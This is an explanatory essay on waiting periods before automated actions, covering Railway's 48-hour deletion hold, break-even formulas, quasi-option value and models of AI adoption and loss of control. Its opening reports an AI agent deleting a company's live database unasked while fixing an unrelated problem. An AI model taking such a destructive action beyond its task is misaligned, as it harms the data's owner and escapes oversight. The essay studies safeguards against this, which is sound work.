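# Deliberate delay before high-stakes automated decisions: when waiting reduces harm and when it adds to it

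## What a deliberate delay is and how it can prevent harm

A deliberate delay is a waiting period between a decision and its execution that gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel the action. Cloud providers wait days before destroying an encryption key, banks hold back suspicious payments, and some governments make gun buyers wait to collect their guns. The practice is old, but it matters more as organisations let software both decide and act, because software leaves almost no natural gap between the two.

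In April 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through other software, deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. Nobody had asked for the deletion. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it ordered PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete the disk volume that held the database. The order came through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and Railway's system carried it out at once. If the same order had been placed in Railway's dashboard, the system would have waited 48 hours, and PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion in that time. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway has since recovered the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours, however it is ordered.

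### The terms

The agent's order was a *mistaken action*, meaning one that its owner would not want if they knew the facts. Let p be the probability that an action is mistaken and H the harm it does if it runs. The 48 hours are a *hold*, the period after a decision when the action has not yet run and someone can still cancel it. The benefit of a hold of length d depends on its *catch rate*, r(d), the probability that someone or something notices a mistaken action and cancels it within that time. The *cost of delay*, c(d), is the loss from executing a correct action d later than necessary, including any harm the action would have prevented. Decision theory uses these quantities to compare expected harm with and without the hold.

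Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and two threads on its support forum show how this delay can help or hinder customers. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the customer egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service and asked Railway to stop the pending deletion of its volume. The data were still intact, and an automated reply pointed to a restoration link that Railway had already emailed to the account's administrator. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, the user had deleted the volume on purpose but could not install a replacement while the old one still counted against the account's resource limit. The user learned that customers could not shorten the wait themselves.

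A *bypass* is any way of carrying out an action without waiting out the hold, such as an emergency override or a bank's list of approved payees. Railway's API was one, and it had already harmed a customer earlier that April. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how two volumes were attached at the same location and the database would not start. To clear the conflict, the customer used the API to delete one of the volumes, which held the production data. Staff replied that the two-day window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway had left the hold off the route that programs use, so the catch rate for API orders was zero, however long the window.

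An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, or whose effects would be nearly as bad to undo as to leave in place. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Under its criteria, full restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, the ability to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change in the meantime. The agent's deletion was therefore hard to recover rather than irreversible, because Railway could get the data back but the customer could not do so alone. Sending a message is irreversible once strangers have read it, even if backups exist.

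Their file experiments also suggest a reason to wait even when an undo command exists. When another person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the old copy erased that person's work in all eight test cases. Cancelling during a hold avoids this problem because the action has not yet changed anything. Waghmare and Sufi used synthetic files and do not claim evidence that their scheme reduces harm in real use, so the paper is useful here for its definitions.

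### Approval, veto and ordinary slowness

If nobody responds, an action under a hold goes ahead, while an action that requires approval does not. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes this distinction in its ranking of ten levels of automation. It places a system that gives the user a limited time to veto an action one level above a system that executes an action once the user approves.

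The same chapter raises a serious objection to holds in high-stakes settings. When a task carries more uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. This rules out a timed veto and even automatic execution after a person approves. The advice works only if an operator has time to act on each suggestion. If one does, a hold is probably the weaker protection. The case for a hold is strongest when there are too many decisions for anyone to approve one by one, or when inaction is itself dangerous.

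A veto is the power to stop an action, and a hold is the time in which to use that power. Either can exist without the other. An administrator may have the right to stop a deletion but no chance to do so if it takes a few milliseconds. If nobody has the authority to cancel an action during a wait, the wait only postpones it.

Real designs mix these elements. Railway lets customers collect changes in a draft that takes effect only when they approve it by pressing a button, and then holds any deletion for two days. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a design for a control layer between AI agents and the systems they act on. The layer holds a deferred action until a person approves or rejects it, a timeout expires or new information comes in. Approval updates the facts that the control layer then uses to re-evaluate the action, rather than releasing the action directly.

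A long response time (the time a system takes to produce an answer) does not provide this protection. Nobody can object to or cancel an answer before it exists, and once it does, a slow system can carry it out as abruptly as a fast one.

### Four ways a hold can prevent harm

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes what Railway's software does in the 48 hours before it deletes a volume. It records when the deletion is due, emails the administrators and waits for a cancellation signal. If the signal comes, the software restores the volume. If the time runs out, it permanently destroys the data. If the process fails, it clears the scheduled deletion and reports the failure. Without the email and the cancellation signal, the delay would only postpone the same loss by two days. A delay prevents harm only when it gives something else time to happen, such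 as someone cancelling the deletion.

One way a delay can prevent harm is by allowing time for new information to arrive. Customers of Amazon's cloud service who delete an encryption key must choose a wait of between 7 and 30 days, according to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. They can also set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use the key during the wait. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* suggests that an owner who gets this warning reconsider, since nobody knew of the attempted use when the owner ordered the deletion. The alarm can only detect attempts made during the wait, so a program that needs the key once a year to open an archive may well not set it off, even within 30 days.

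Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, gives a parallel case from the automated policing of social media. A post threatens to kill someone, and later posts reveal that the person threatened is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. More computing power could not have extracted that context from the first post. Susser adds that people who know each other may never put such context in writing.

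A hold can also prevent harm when a person or a program checks the decision, even if no new facts turn up. The customer who deleted the wrong volume might have told the two apart on a second look. But people who rely on automation check its decisions badly, so a longer hold does not guarantee that they will catch more errors. The FAA chapter describes two forms of automation bias: failing to notice that something has gone wrong, and accepting an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence. According to the chapter, early training may help newcomers with the second, but is less likely to help with the first or with the errors of experts.

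A delay can give pressure or deception time to wear off. If a caller frightens someone into emptying a savings account, that person may have calmed down or spoken to a relative by the next morning. But a program that has accepted a forged instruction will still treat it as valid two days later, so delaying an automated decision helps here only if the deceived party is the person who started the program, or if someone else reviews the order.

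Finally, the reason for acting may disappear during the delay. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can add and remove copies of a program as demand changes. According to KodeKloud, a training site, it is typically set to add copies immediately but remove them only after five minutes of sustained low use. If demand returns within those five minutes, the copies stay. This works because the system keeps checking demand. A plain timer such as Railway's would miss the change because it checks only whether someone has cancelled.

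### Which actions have to wait

A fixed hold applies to every action of a given kind, whatever the circumstances. Examples are Railway's 48-hour hold and the wait on encryption keys once the owner has set its length. Fixed holds are easy to understand and hard to argue around, but they delay correct actions just as long as mistaken ones.

Other holds depend on a risk score. A bank's fraud software, for example, may stop only the payments it rates as suspicious. This avoids delaying most correct actions but lets through any mistake that scores low. Waghmare and Sufi measured a version of this trade-off by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs against several rules for when to stop and ask a person. They could tie a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of the runs. A rule that stopped only high-severity actions would have caught 9 of the 29 and interrupted harmless runs 1,087 times.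 A rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have caught 18, with 1,895 interruptions. Their own rule, which also stops actions that can send data out once the agent has read some, would have caught all 29, with 1,904 interruptions.

These rules require approval instead of starting a timer, but choosing what to stop is the same problem. The result is fragile because all 11 extra catches depend on treating visits to web pages as a possible route for leaks. This was also a replay, so nobody answered the requests and no harm was averted.

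An asymmetric hold delays penalties and deletions but lets rescue happen immediately. Abdelwahab summarizes Railway's rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and the Kubernetes settings follow the same logic. This is because a business may lose its records if a volume is deleted by mistake, whereas keeping one two days too long only takes up some storage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

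Penalties can be hard to tell from rescues because some actions are both. Taking down an abusive post penalises its author and protects its target, and deleting a leaked file destroys data while limiting the leak. An asymmetric rule has to specify in advance whose harm counts and what happens when information is missing. In the code Abdelwahab published when Railway extended the hold to volumes, an order that lacked a user's identity or a record of the change triggered immediate deletion, the opposite of what the company's own rule would suggest.

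### Speed as a moral question

So far the case for waiting has rested on losses to the owner of the action. Susser argues that the speed of automated decisions also matters to the people being judged. He distinguishes how long a decision takes, when it intervenes, how often it recurs and how people experience it, and his main point is about the last. We judge people partly to influence what they do next, and they need time to understand a judgment before they can accept or resist it, as well as time to challenge it if they want to. When decisions come too fast and too often, people may see them as impossible to challenge and refuse to regard them as legitimate.

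In two of Susser's examples, institutions grant delay according to people's status. Car lenders install devices that can disable a car remotely as soon as the borrower misses a payment, and use them mainly on borrowers with poor credit, while other borrowers get time to catch up. Facebook, in a programme known internally as XCheck, sent posts by politicians and celebrities to better-trained staff for slower review before deciding whether to remove them, while ordinary users' posts could be taken down at once.

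This also covers cases that the definition of a mistaken action leaves out. The lender may know all the facts and still want the car disabled, so it has made no mistake from its point of view, but the borrower may have had a right to answer first. A hold protects that right only if the notice goes to the borrower. Railway's email goes to the account's administrator, which protects the owner of the data but not anyone else who depends on the database. *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

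An appeal after a decision lets people contest it without delaying it, but appeals can take time and money of their own. In Susser's account of content moderation, platforms that removed posts quickly and wrongly ended up building slow and expensive appeals processes, so the time they saved on removals went into appeals. This may still be acceptable when the platform can restore the post. The argument for a hold is stronger when an action is irreversible, because an appeal would come too late.

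Susser argues that each institution has its own norms about time, and that automation can upset them by making things too fast or too slow, so slower is not always better. Criminal defendants, for example, have a right to a speedy trial, partly because they may be detained while they wait, but people expect legislatures to be slow. His argument is conceptual, and he describes his remarks on how people experience speed as speculation. It gives a reason to count the chance to answer as a benefit of waiting, but does not measure that benefit.

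### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether a particular hold does more good than harm depends on p, H, r(d) and c(d), and no single kind of evidence is enough to estimate all four. Theory cannot supply their values, but it can show which values make waiting worthwhile and how the answer changes if harm accumulates during the wait or people adapt to a delay they know about.

Experiments come closer to measuring the catch rate. Researchers can separate the effect of the delay from everything else by randomly assigning people to wait or not, though the waits usually last only seconds or minutes and participants have little at stake. Studies of changes in the law cover long waits with real stakes, but other things change at the same time, and researchers can seldom tell from a fall in deaths or losses which of the four mechanisms produced it.

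Operating records, such as the logs of software updates or stock exchanges, cover far more decisions than any experiment could. They can show how often people cancel, wait or use a bypass. But a cancellation may reflect a change of mind rather than a caught mistake, and the records omit mistakes that nobody noticed. Accident reports give the most detail on how a hold failed or how its absence let a mistake through, but they cover failures, so they provide little information about rates. The forum thread on the wrongly deleted volume shows that Railway's API offered a way around the hold and that a customer lost a production volume through it. It does not show how many deletions the same API carried out correctly that day, or how many of those customers would have resented a two-day wait.

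## Theory: comparing expected harm now and after a wait

A hold delays every action an automated system takes, in return for a chance to stop the few that are mistaken. The hold is worthwhile if the average harm across many similar actions is lower with it than without it.

### The break-even condition

If a system acts immediately, the expected harm is pH, where p is the probability that the action is a mistake and H is the harm a mistake would do. A correct action taken on time counts as zero harm.

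A hold of length d changes this in three ways. People catch some mistaken actions, so the expected harm from mistakes falls to p(1 − r(d))H. Correct actions run late, at a cost of c(d) each. And people sometimes cancel a correct action because they wrongly take it for a mistake. If f(d) is the probability of such a false cancellation and B is the further loss it causes, the expected harm with a hold is:

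p(1 − r(d))H + (1 − p)[c(d) + f(d)B]

Waiting is better when this total is smaller than pH, which simplifies to:

p · r(d) · H > (1 − p)[c(d) + f(d)B]

The left side is the harm people prevent by cancelling mistakes, and the right side is the harm the hold does to correct actions. If one action in a hundred is mistaken, the benefit of catching it has to outweigh the harm of delaying the other 99. High stakes are not enough to justify a hold, because if nobody can recognise the mistake during the wait, r(d) is zero and so is the left side, however large H is.

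The loss from delay should exclude anything people learn during the wait, because that information belongs in the catch rate and would otherwise be counted twice. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013), a paper on computer support for urgent decisions, defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. Both values use the same beliefs about the situation, so the difference includes only the loss from being late. Vista-I, an early decision-support system, used this measure to choose which possible faults to display first.

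The condition also assumes that a mistaken action does the same harm whether it runs now or later, that no separate danger continues during the wait, and that people don't change their behaviour because they know about the hold. It treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. If the larger loss would bankrupt an owner, they should enter a higher figure for H.

### The best length of a hold

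To find the best length, we need to know how quickly people notice mistakes. A simple assumption is that they would eventually notice a share R of them, and that they notice these at a steady rate λ, so that:

r(d) = R(1 − e^(−λd))

The catch rate rises quickly at first and then levels off at R. When people do notice a mistake, they take 1/λ on average to notice it. Suppose also that each hour of delay adds a fixed amount of harm, k, so c(d) = kd, and that nobody cancels correct actions.

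Lengthening the hold by a moment then reduces the expected harm from mistakes at a rate of pHRλe^(−λd) and adds delay costs at a rate of (1 − p)k. The first rate shrinks as the hold gets longer, because people have already caught most of the mistakes they can catch, while the second stays the same. The best length is where the two are equal:

d* = (1/λ) ln[pHRλ / ((1 − p)k)]

If the ratio inside the brackets is below 1, even the first moment of waiting adds more expected harm than it prevents, so the best hold is zero.

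In an example with invented numbers, one action in a hundred is mistaken (p = 0.01) and does $1,000,000 of harm. People would eventually notice 80% of mistakes (R = 0.8), taking two hours on average (λ = 0.5 per hour), and delaying a correct action costs $500 an hour. At first, waiting prevents $4,000 of expected harm per hour and adds $495, a ratio of about 8.1, so the best hold is about 4.2 hours. Expected harm, including the cost of delay, falls from $10,000 per action to about $5,060.

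| Length of hold | Expected harm from missed mistakes | Expected cost of delaying correct actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1 hour | $6,850 | $500 | $7,350 |
| 4.2 hours | $2,990 | $2,070 | $5,060 |
| 8 hours | $2,150 | $3,960 | $6,110 |
| 16 hours | $2,000 | $7,920 | $9,920 |
| 24 hours | $2,000 | $11,880 | $13,880 |

The first hour of delay prevents about $3,150 of expected harm at a cost of about $500. The fifth hour prevents only about $430. By 24 hours, the hold does more harm than no hold would, even though people catch nearly every mistake they can.

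If delay costs $5,000 an hour instead of $500, the ratio falls below 1 and the best hold is zero. If R is zero, any hold adds cost with no benefit.

The best length for a hold grows only with the logarithm of H, the harm from a mistake, so raising H tenfold, to $10 million, adds only 4.6 hours. The time people take to notice a mistake can matter more. If delay cost $5 an hour, the best hold in the example would be about 13 hours. If people also took 20 hours on average to notice a mistake, it would be about 88 hours. This may be why Railway's two-day hold on deletions is reasonable, since delay costs little there and a customer may take a day or more to realise that something is missing.

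The smooth curve for r(d) assumes that someone is watching from the start. Suppose an office closes on Friday evening and nobody looks at its alerts until Monday morning. A 48-hour hold starting at closing time ends on Sunday evening, before anyone can catch a mistake, while a 72-hour hold might catch most mistakes. A hold that ends before people are back at work is worse than none, because it delays the decision without catching anything.

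Owners seldom know p well. In the example, if one action in a thousand is mistaken, no hold is worthwhile, and a 4.2-hour hold wastes about $1,390 per action. If one in ten is mistaken, the best hold is about nine hours, but a 4.2-hour hold still achieves about 91% of the possible saving. A moderate hold is a reasonable choice when p could be anywhere in this range, because underestimating p is more expensive than overestimating it.

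False cancellations can undo the benefit. If wrongly cancelling a correct action costs $100,000, the 4.2-hour hold stops being worthwhile once people cancel about 5% of correct actions. At that rate, out of 10,000 actions, they would stop about 70 of the 100 mistaken ones and 495 correct ones.

### Why a hold should end

A similar trade-off arises when a program has to decide how long to wait for a person's answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), using Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and handled other chores for a research group. For example, an assistant could ask its user whether to delay a meeting, then make the decision itself if no answer came within five minutes.

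To calculate the value of this plan, Scerri and colleagues consider each moment before the deadline when the user might answer. They subtract the harm from waiting until that moment from the quality of the user's decision, then multiply the result by the probability that the user answers then. They add up these results and include the same calculation for the case where no answer comes and the assistant decides at the deadline. The assistant should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the user decide.

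If the user is equally likely to answer at every moment and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, then an assistant that was right to hand over the decision should wait indefinitely. This consequence looks inconsistent with the 4.2-hour hold, because the hold formula makes the same two assumptions but gives a definite end to the wait.

The reason is that silence means different things in the two cases. A user who has to answer would do so whether the answer is yes or no, so a lack of response isn't evidence for either. During a hold, people respond only if they see a problem, so if they are actually checking, each hour without a response lowers the probability that there is one. In the invented example, the probability that an action is mistaken falls from 1% to about 0.3% after 4.2 hours without a cancellation, which is too low to justify waiting another hour. If nobody is checking,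 the probability stays at 1% and the hold only delays the action.

The best length for a hold also depends on how quickly people respond. In one version of their model, Scerri and colleagues found that gaining extra time was most valuable when the chance of a response was neither very low nor very high, because an unresponsive user would probably not use the time and a quick one would not need it. The value of a hold follows much the same pattern. If people take 20 hours on average to notice a mistake, and delay costs $500 an hour, the best hold is zero. If they take half an hour, the best hold is about 1.7 hours, and expected harm falls to about $3,110.

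In an early version of Electric Elves, one assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its time limit expired and it had to decide on its own. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else. Each postponement did little harm, but the harm added up, so a system that can renew a hold needs to count the total harm from all the renewals it is likely to make.

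### When to stop checking

A fixed hold lasts the same length of time whatever people find during it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evidence determines when to stop checking. After each new piece of evidence, the person checking calculates the ratio of how probable all the evidence so far would be if the action were mistaken to how probable it would be if the action were correct. They cancel the action if the ratio rises above an upper limit, execute it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keep checking.

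The limits depend on the error rates the owner will tolerate. Suppose the owner accepts missing 20% of mistaken actions and wrongly cancelling 2.5% of correct ones. Under Wald's approximations, the upper limit is 0.8/0.025, or 32, and the lower limit is 0.2/0.975, or about 0.21.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistaken action fails each check with probability 0.6 and a correct action with probability 0.1. A failed check multiplies the ratio by 6, and a passed check multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Two failures give a ratio of 36, so the person cancels. Two passes give 0.20, so the action runs. One of each gives 2.7, so checking continues, and it takes longer only in these ambiguous cases.

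When the checks are independent and their error rates are known, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average. Most of the cancelled actions can still be fine. If only 1% of actions are mistaken to begin with, two failed checks raise the probability of a mistake to about 27%, so almost three in four of the actions cancelled at that point would have been fine. Cancelling is still sensible when a missed mistake costs $1 million and a false cancellation costs $100,000. An owner who knows p and the costs can use them to set the limits instead of choosing error rates directly.

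Wald's insight, that people should keep looking while the evidence is unclear and looking longer loses little, also holds when there are several actions to choose from. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) found that delaying an irreversible choice is optimal when the alternatives are hard to tell apart at first and waiting loses relatively little. The paper gives the example of a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. When the other aircraft's position is uncertain, the system may do better to delay its advice until it is clear whether the pilot should climb or descend.

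The hold also has to be long enough for whatever does the checking. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) studies monitors that watch AI agents and raise an alert when a task seems to be failing. It proves that, for an ideal monitor that makes the best use of its information, the best time to raise the alert stays the same or moves later as designers give more weight to accuracy and less to speed. This suggests that designers who make a real monitor more cautious to reduce false alarms may also have to lengthen the hold so that alerts arrive before the action runs.

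### Quasi-option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed a more general account of why waiting can be valuable. They considered whether to develop a wilderness when its value was uncertain and development would be permanent. They showed that a project with a positive expected value can still be worth postponing, because the decision-maker has time to learn more. Economists call the value of that learning the *quasi-option value*.

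Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use *option value*, a similar term from finance, in a slightly different sense, to mean the net gain from being able to postpone a decision, compared with having to choose now or never. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out the exact relationship between the two concepts.

For example, an irreversible action might yield +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the owner waits, they learn which outcome the action would have, but a good action then yields only +9. There are four plans to compare.

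| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1.0 |
| Never act | 0 | 0.0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 | 0.3 |
| Wait, learn, and act only if it is good | 0.7 × 9 | 6.3 |

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning, or 6.3 − 0.3 = 6.0. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of the best available plan minus the value of acting now or never acting, whichever is higher, or 6.3 − 1.0 = 5.3. They differ because only the Dixit-Pindyck value subtracts what the owner could have had by acting immediately.

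A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. Suppose a good action pays only 1 after the wait. Waiting and learning is now worth 0.7, and waiting without learning is worth nothing, since the owner would then do better not to act. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.7, but acting now is better because it is worth 1.0. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. Under Traeger's rule, the owner should act now only if the expected gain over never acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the original example, that gain is 1.0, which is less than 6.0 + 0.3, so waiting is better.

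The break-even condition for a hold has the same structure. If the owner would execute the action without new information, and nobody cancels correct actions, the quasi-option value of the hold is p · r(d) · H, the left side of the condition. In the 4.2-hour example, this is about $7,010. Subtracting the $2,070 cost of delaying correct actions leaves about $4,940, the Dixit-Pindyck value.

Writers use the terms inconsistently, so published figures can be confusing. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the two immediate commitments. By that definition, the quasi-option value in the example would be 5.3, the figure Traeger assigns to Dixit and Pindyck.

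Estimates of its size are scarce and vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which the prospect of learning justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents valued another year to learn at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result shows how much a few hours' notice of an automated action is worth to an owner, but the Costa Rican one suggests that better estimates of H and p may matter more than a refined theory of waiting.

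The theory also makes learning look safer than it is. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, proves that better information never has negative value to someone who makes the best use of it. But people who review automated actions don't always do so. A misleading clue may lead them to cancel a correct action, so the information makes their decision worse. The break-even condition accounts for this through f(d), and a hold with enough false cancellations would do harm even if the delay itself caused no harm.

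### When only acting reveals the harm

All of this assumes that information arrives while the owner waits. Graham-Tomasi states this assumption explicitly, saying that what decision-makers learn doesn't depend on what they do. If it does, they may learn nothing by waiting, and the main argument for a hold fails.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, trace this objection to two 1984 economics papers, one by Miller and Lad and one by Freeman. Those papers showed that if people can learn the effects of using up a natural resource only by using some of it, they should start by using at least a small part. For example, leaving land undrilled doesn't reveal whether there is oil under it, and a deeper well is more likely to reveal this than a shallow one.

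Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies the same idea to calls for a pause on AI. He responds in part to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, in which Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually because it can learn about the dangers over time. Gans reads them as assuming that this learning happens whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing.

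In his two-period model, AI brings a known benefit in each period but may also cause damage that exceeds the benefit. If AI is harmful, the probability that society discovers this in the first period equals the share of possible uses it has adopted, so society learns nothing without adoption and finds out for certain whether AI is harmful if it adopts every use.

Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the possible damage is 3 and the probability of damage is 35%. A payoff in the second period counts 90% as much as one in the first. If society can't learn more about the damage, adoption isn't worthwhile, because its expected value is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 per period. But if society can reverse the adoption, it should adopt fully at once. It expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, finds out whether the technology is harmful, and continues only if it isn't. The second period adds an expected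 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, for a total of about 0.54.

If society can't reverse the adoption, full adoption is worth about −0.10, because society would have to live with any damage it discovered. Adopting a little under half in the first period is worth about +0.09, because it limits the permanent damage while giving society a fair chance of discovering it.

In the reversible case, Gans's payoffs justify full adoption in this example up to a 49% probability of damage. The threshold printed in his January 2024 manuscript has a sign error in the denominator and would give about 90%. The error doesn't affect his general argument. He summarises how learning affects first-period adoption as follows, where an optimist expects the benefit to exceed the damage on average and a pessimist expects the reverse.

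| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| Without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

The objection is sound, but it applies more to general policies than to single actions. A company that never lets an AI agent delete anything will learn little about how often the agent's deletions are mistaken. If the company allows deletions and then reverses the policy after a bad result, this is Gans's reversible case. But the deletion that led to the reversal may be permanent, and then the company has no second period in which to make better use of that database.

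A hold of a few hours also differs from a pause on adoption because most actions still go ahead, and the owner sees their results a little later. The owner does lose information about cancelled actions. If reviewers stop everything that looks suspicious, nobody learns how many of those actions would have been harmless, and estimates of p and f(d) may stay wrong for years. One remedy is to let some suspicious actions through when the possible harm is small and compare the results with the reviewers' predictions.

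### Trying the action on a small scale

A decision-maker can sometimes start small instead of acting in full or waiting. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause on development, so that people can discover harms early enough to limit them.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers a company that can deploy a new AI system fully, run a limited pilot or wait. If the company deploys fully, it starts benefiting at once but can't recover the cost and may be stuck with an ageing design. Waiting lets it see how the technology develops before deciding. A pilot also leaves the decision open, and it improves the company's ability to use the technology later.

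In Tewari's model, a system's value is the company's capability multiplied by the technology's quality. In his example, the company has a capability of 0.8 and deployment costs 2, so deploying later pays off only if the technology's quality reaches at least 2.5. A pilot raises capability to 1.2, which lowers that threshold to about 1.7. The pilot is better than waiting if the expected gain from this improvement, discounted to the present, exceeds the pilot's cost.

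In one of his cases, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the company can easily upgrade what it installs, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. When he assumes slower technical progress, the pilot is worth −0.103, less than waiting. A pilot is therefore not always a sensible compromise, and it only adds expense if it teaches the company nothing it can use later.

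Tewari discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI, and his numbers are not estimates from real companies. He also assumes that a pilot always produces a known amount of learning, which makes the company better at using AI. A trial before a high-stakes action is instead meant to find out whether the action is a mistake. His distinction between piloting and waiting is still useful, but the calculation has to change for this kind of trial.

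Suppose the owner runs a share s of an action immediately as a trial and holds the rest. If the action is mistaken, the trial reveals this with probability g in time for the owner to cancel the rest. When harm is proportional to how much of the action has run, the trial prevents expected harm of p · g · (1 − s) · H, while holding the whole action for the same time prevents p · r(d) · H. The trial prevents more harm when g(1 − s) is greater than r(d).

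In the 4.2-hour example, people catch about 70% of mistakes by looking at an action before it runs. Suppose that a trial run of 5% of the action would reveal 90% of mistakes in the same time. The trial would prevent about 86% of the harm, and expected harm would be about $3,400 instead of $5,060. The advantage is greatest when people can't recognise a mistake in advance, because a plain hold is then useless while a trial may still reveal it.

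Being able to learn from both waiting and acting can also make people more cautious overall. Attanasi and Montesano found that in this situation, the possibility of a test can lead a decision-maker to preserve more of a natural resource, because they may develop part of it when they would otherwise have developed all of it.

A trial may harm people other than those running it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited group. They assume that the first few users reveal the most, so some testing is worthwhile even when a full release would be expected to do harm. They give Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

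In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer tests on too many people because it ignores most of the harm to others and is too optimistic about the risks. They propose that a regulator decide whether a test is necessary, and then use the results to decide whether the developer may release the system more widely. Their argument for testing depends on being able to withdraw the system afterwards, because if the first release is irreversible, the information comes too late to be of use.

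The same limit applies to single actions. A company can change the prices on 5% of its products and restore them if customers complain, but sending a confidential file to one outsider may do as much harm as sending it to twenty, because the first recipient can pass it on. Harm is then not proportional to s, and even a small trial risks most of H. A hold is the better choice here, provided someone can recognise the mistake before the file goes out.

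## Theory: when danger continues during the wait

The confidential file does no harm while it waits to be sent, but many automated actions are meant to stop something that is already going wrong. Suppose security software detects an intruder on a server and is about to wipe the server. A hold gives the owner time to notice a false alarm and save the data, but it also gives a real intruder more time to steal data or spread to other machines.

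The break-even condition assumed that no separate danger continued during the wait. That assumption fails when an intruder is on the server, because the intruder does more harm the longer no one acts. Delaying the wipe postpones the harm from wiping but adds to the harm from the intruder.

Three papers from 2026 drop that assumption. They analyze when to build or release AI systems, using assumed rather than measured numbers. Only the structure of their arguments applies to a hold on a single action.

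### Step hazard and state hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that is developing increasingly capable AI and might irreversibly lose control of it. The model uses a distinction between step hazard and state hazard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability the company adds, not on how quickly. *State hazard* is the danger of operating the current model, and it builds up every month.

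If the company develops at half speed, it takes the same steps but spends twice as long at each level of capability. Unless it learns something useful in the extra time, its total step hazard stays the same and its total state hazard doubles. During a complete pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

Slower development can therefore be more dangerous. In one of Gan's examples, a limit on the computing power used for research lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research makes no progress in that time, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

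### When a month of delay is worth taking

To decide whether to pause at time t, Gan compares two quantities. The *hazard still ahead*, A(t), is all the danger that remains, from both steps and time, if development continues as planned. The *hazard of standing still*, w(t), is the monthly danger from the current model while development is on hold. If m is the rate at which the company gains safety knowledge during the pause, measured by how much it reduces later danger, a short delay is worth taking when:

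mA(t) > w(t)

The left side is the later danger that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the danger of keeping the current model for that month.

In Gan's main example, development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan adds the monthly hazards into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start, the current model adds 0.00235 to H each month, and safety research at its usual pace has an m of about 0.086. Each month of pause at that point therefore lowers H by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

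The result depends on what the company does during the pause, because that determines m.

| Activity during the pause | Hazard saved per month at the start | When a pause stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that improves safety | −0.002 | It never is |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research continues at its usual pace | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
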